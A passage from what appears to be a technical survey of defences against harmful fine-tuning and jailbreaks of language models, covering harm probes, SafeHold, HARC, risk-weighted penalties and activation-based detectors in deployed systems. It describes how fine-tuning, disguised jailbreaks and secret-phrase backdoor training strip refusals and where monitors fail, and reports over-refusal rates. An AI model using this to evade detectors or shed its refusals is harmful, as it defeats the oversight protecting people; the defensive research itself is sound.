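The method assumes that users don't have the model's weights. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an open-weight release would need additional defences that act on the weights. Filtering suits open-weight models better, because a person who downloads one has to teach it the missing knowledge. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered version and giving trusted users a fully capable one. They found that a developer could train knowledge with both good and bad uses back into a filtered model fairly efficiently.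 Token Inoculation could in principle offer both levels of access from a single model, if the developer's software supplied the token only for trusted users.

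## Using the harm signal to detect requests or restore refusal

Token Inoculation left the hazardous knowledge in the model and added a new token to control access to it. A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and use the model's existing harm signal, either by training the model to refuse when the signal is present or by running a detector on it. Both options require the signal to remain when refusal fails.

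### Readable harm in models that comply

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model specialised for programming, and on two Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. Afterwards the models complied with 97 to 98 percent of harmful cybersecurity requests. They also trained probes on each model before and after fine-tuning, using 300 harmful and 300 benign requests from CySecBench, a set of security prompts. In late layers, the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.97 for all three models.

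Zhao and colleagues had already found that harm scores barely change after narrow fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues, however, trained a new probe for each version of a model, so their result shows only that the two kinds of request stayed separable. The fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness direction by an average of 54 degrees across five models, and by 72 degrees in the smaller Llama. A detector fitted before the fine-tuning might therefore miss requests that a refitted one would catch. The probe's prompts also all came from one collection, so their phrasing may have made the task easier.

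A model can also begin to refuse and then produce harmful content anyway. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on harmful code, the researchers sorted 110 harmful requests by the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. That probability was above 90 percent for 32 requests, yet for 22 of them the model opened with a refusal and then produced harmful content.

Their defence, SafeHold, is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data but run the training themselves. The company chooses eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal in advance. At every training step it adds two terms to the loss on the customer's data:

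$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

Here q_i(v) is the probability that the original model would begin its reply to prompt i with token v, and p_i(v) is the same probability in the model being trained. The anchor term is zero if these probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave a refusal word 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the anchor term for that prompt is about 1.36. The refusal term trains the model to predict every word of the standard refusal, so that it doesn't stop refusing after the first few words.

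The table gives the average share of harmful coding requests that five models answered, over three benchmarks.

| Treatment | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0 |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1 |
| Anchor term only | 71.9 |
| Anchor term and first word of the refusal | 61.7 |
| Refusal term only | 43.3 |
| SafeHold (both terms) | 23.1 |

The best of five existing defences left the rate at 47.4 percent. SafeHold's models refused 2.7 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts and scored higher on average than the original models on a standard programming test.

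These gains may be fragile. The comparison of the terms used one random seed, and the results were very sensitive to the weight on the refusal term. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B answered 35 percent of harmful requests at the default weight, 70 percent at half that weight, and 59 percent at double. All five models did best at the default weight, so the researchers may have fitted it to these benchmarks, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

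SafeHold trains refusal on eight general prompts, without reading the harm signal. The trained models refused most harmful coding requests and few harmless ones. The surviving harm signal could explain why refusal spread so selectively, but Tian and colleagues didn't test this. They did find that the harmfulness direction had turned by only 20 degrees in the defended models.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

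*HARC* presents a fine-tuning method, also called HARC, that acts directly on the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32 and drops between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle.

The researchers also computed both directions from the model's replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction is the activations for harmful answers minus those for harmless ones, and the refusal direction is the activations for refusals minus those for harmful answers. They got the harmful answers by removing the model's refusal direction while it wrote. In late layers, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama but 0.69 in Qwen, so they are much less distinct in Qwen's replies than in its prompts.

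Measuring the harm signal during the reply can reveal harm that the prompt concealed. In Llama, jailbreaks that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact. Reworded requests suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as programming tasks suppressed both the harm signal and refusal. Once the model began to answer, the harm signal was strong for the persona and reworded prompts and weaker for the programming prompts.

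HARC trains the model to show both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activations at the end of the template and the refusal direction. The losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\ p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ p_{\text{ref}})$$

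A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, with 0.4 coming from the weak refusal signal. The researchers apply the same losses to the replies, using directions computed from the replies. They apply these losses at the two to four layers where harmfulness and refusal are most distinct, and they recompute the directions every 200 steps because training moves them. Another loss term, with ten times the weight of the others, keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to its original answers. A fourth term trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts.

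The researchers call this coupling, but no term in the training loss makes refusal depend on harm. Each signal rises separately on prompts that people labelled harmful. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the trained layers, which is consistent with a link between them. A more direct test would add the harmfulness direction to the trained model's activations and check whether this causes more refusals than it did before training.

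The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with Circuit Breakers, which disrupts activations on harmful text. The attack score runs from 0 to 1 and averages a judge model's ratings of replies to four kinds of jailbreak, so it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | Llama attack score | Llama: XSTest harmless prompts refused (%) | Qwen attack score | Qwen: XSTest harmless prompts refused (%) |
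|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9 | 0.632 | 9.1 |
| Refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9 | 0.257 | 33.9 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3 | 0.509 | 5.7 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5 | 0.133 | 2.6 |

HARC barely changed average scores on general ability. Part of its improvement against jailbreaks came from a loss term that keeps harmless answers stable, which ordinary refusal training lacks. Training with that term and the refusal text, but without the direction losses, gave an attack score over three of the jailbreaks of 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the direction losses lowered the scores to 0.120 and 0.173, which is the best evidence that training on the directions helps. Using direction losses on both prompts and replies was no better than using them on prompts alone, which gave a slightly lower score on Qwen (0.147).

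HARC depends on an existing harm signal. Requests disguised as programming tasks produced very little harm signal in the prompt, and HARC lowered their attack score only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. In 70-billion-parameter models, HARC reduced the other attack scores to 0.1 or less, but the models refused more harmless prompts. On CoCoNot, which tests for unnecessary refusal, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 7.4 percent in Llama and from 2.7 to 14.8 percent in Qwen. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew how the defence worked.

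### A risk score that restrains fine-tuning

SafeHold applies the same restraint to every example that a customer submits. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the restraint with an estimate of risk. Their loss combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stay close}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s$$

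The risk score s runs from 0 to 1. If β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a request with s = 0.75 gets β = 0.7, and the model learns mostly to behave as it did before. A harmless request with s near 0 gets β near 0.1, so the model learns freely from it.

One source of s is a linear probe on the original model's activations at the last input token, with scores pooled across layers. The original model stays frozen, so the rotation that Tian and colleagues measured can't affect the probe. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for every model tested. The other source, which takes more compute, is a separate language model that rates the harmfulness of replies. The main text doesn't specify which source produced the results below.

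Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered for three of the models.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed penalty | Penalty set by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4 | 97.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

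Most of the protection came from adding a penalty, whether fixed or variable. Since every training example was harmful, a good probe would give all of them high scores and the penalty would stay strong throughout, so the test can't show the advantage of varying it. The difference was larger when Goel and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests only if a secret phrase was present. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 92 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 21 percent with the fixed penalty and 4 percent with the variable one. But that training data paired harmful requests with either refusals or harmful answers, so a probe that read only the requests would again give them all high scores, and a stronger average penalty could explain the gain. Testing whether the method keeps models safe with little loss of useful learning would require comparing the two penalties at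 equal safety on data that mixes harmless and harmful examples.

### Detectors in deployed systems

A company can also use the harm signal without retraining the model, by running a probe on activations that the model computes anyway, as Latent Guard does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judges the request together with the reply so far, so it can use signs of harm that appear only once the model starts answering.

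The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations from all layers at each token. Its training labels cover whole exchanges, which creates a problem when a harmless opening leads to a harmful ending. Ordinary training would push the probe to call the opening harmful as well. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, giving a smoothed score z_t, and weight the loss at each token by

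$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

A token with a score of 4 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of 0. The probe therefore incurs a small penalty for labeling the opening harmless and a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

The probe uses almost no compute. The researchers estimate that reading all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The table compares this system with three earlier designs, with the previous generation's compute set to 100.

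| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused (%) | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.0051 |

The figures in the last column come from people Anthropic paid to attack the systems. They spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious failure but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. With only one failure, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The cost saving is therefore much better established than the security gain.

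The 0.05 percent, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month of scoring live traffic without blocking it. Nobody sorted the flagged exchanges into harmful and harmless ones, so this is not strictly a false-alarm rate, but most flags were probably mistakes because few users seek weapons. The rate can also be higher for particular users than the average over all traffic. If biology made up 1 percent of exchanges and received all the flags, 5 percent of biology exchanges would be flagged.

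When Cunningham and colleagues set each detector to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chat, their probe caught almost as many attacks as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, as we would expect if the probe responds partly to topic. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers of different sizes did, and combining them worked better than using either alone. False alarms from the probe matter less in a two-stage system, where a larger classifier can overrule the probe. In OpenAI's system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, the first stage only checks whether an exchange concerns biology.

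Probes have trouble with inputs unlike their training data. For example, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. One possible reason is that longer inputs contain more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. Suppose a probe flags an input if any token scores high, and each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. It would wrongly flag about 1 percent of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 63 percent of those with 100,000. Averaging the scores over all tokens avoids this, but a short harmful passage would then barely change the score of a long document.

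Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose new probe designs that handle longer inputs. They tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, including conversations with several turns and attackers who adapted to the probe. Google has since used such probes in public versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their offline comparison of probes and classifiers to at most 20,000 tokens, so it gives little evidence about very long inputs.

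### Detection and removal, with and without the weights

The right choice depends mainly on who controls the weights. The table sets out what each approach offers.

| Approach | Developer keeps the weights | Developer releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on activations | Checks every exchange, and the developer can refit it when attacks change | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
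| Stronger refusal, as in HARC | Needs no extra system at run time | Further training can undo it, and the knowledge is still there |
| Filtering or unlearning | Protects even if a detector fails, but also deprives legitimate users | An attacker has to restore the missing knowledge |

For a developer who keeps the weights, detection has a clear advantage on the influenza question because the model can keep helping vaccine researchers, and the developer can adjust the threshold or exempt trusted users without retraining. However, a dangerous request that evades both the detector and the model's own refusal gets an informed answer. Filtering the training data makes that answer less informed, so a developer could reasonably use both methods for knowledge with little legitimate use.

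When customers fine-tune a hosted model, the developer still controls the servers, so it can apply SafeHold or a risk-based penalty and keep the detector running. But if fine-tuning rotates the harmfulness direction by 54 degrees, a probe fitted to the original model may no longer work on the customer's version. The developer would then have to refit the probe for each customer or also run each request through an unmodified copy of the model, which takes more compute.

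Once the weights are public, a detector protects only the people who choose to run it. Training the model to refuse more reliably doesn't help much either. *HARC* reports that training on about 160 harmful examples returned its Llama model to its original behaviour, roughly as many as for ordinary refusal training. Undoing Circuit Breakers took about 400. The paper suggests that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's activations, which would also explain why it does little damage to other abilities.

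An attacker needs so few examples because the model already has the knowledge, and the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text. These figures come from different models and measure different things, but the gap is very large. Filtering is not a permanent barrier, though, because an attacker can teach the model the missing knowledge or supply it in the prompt.
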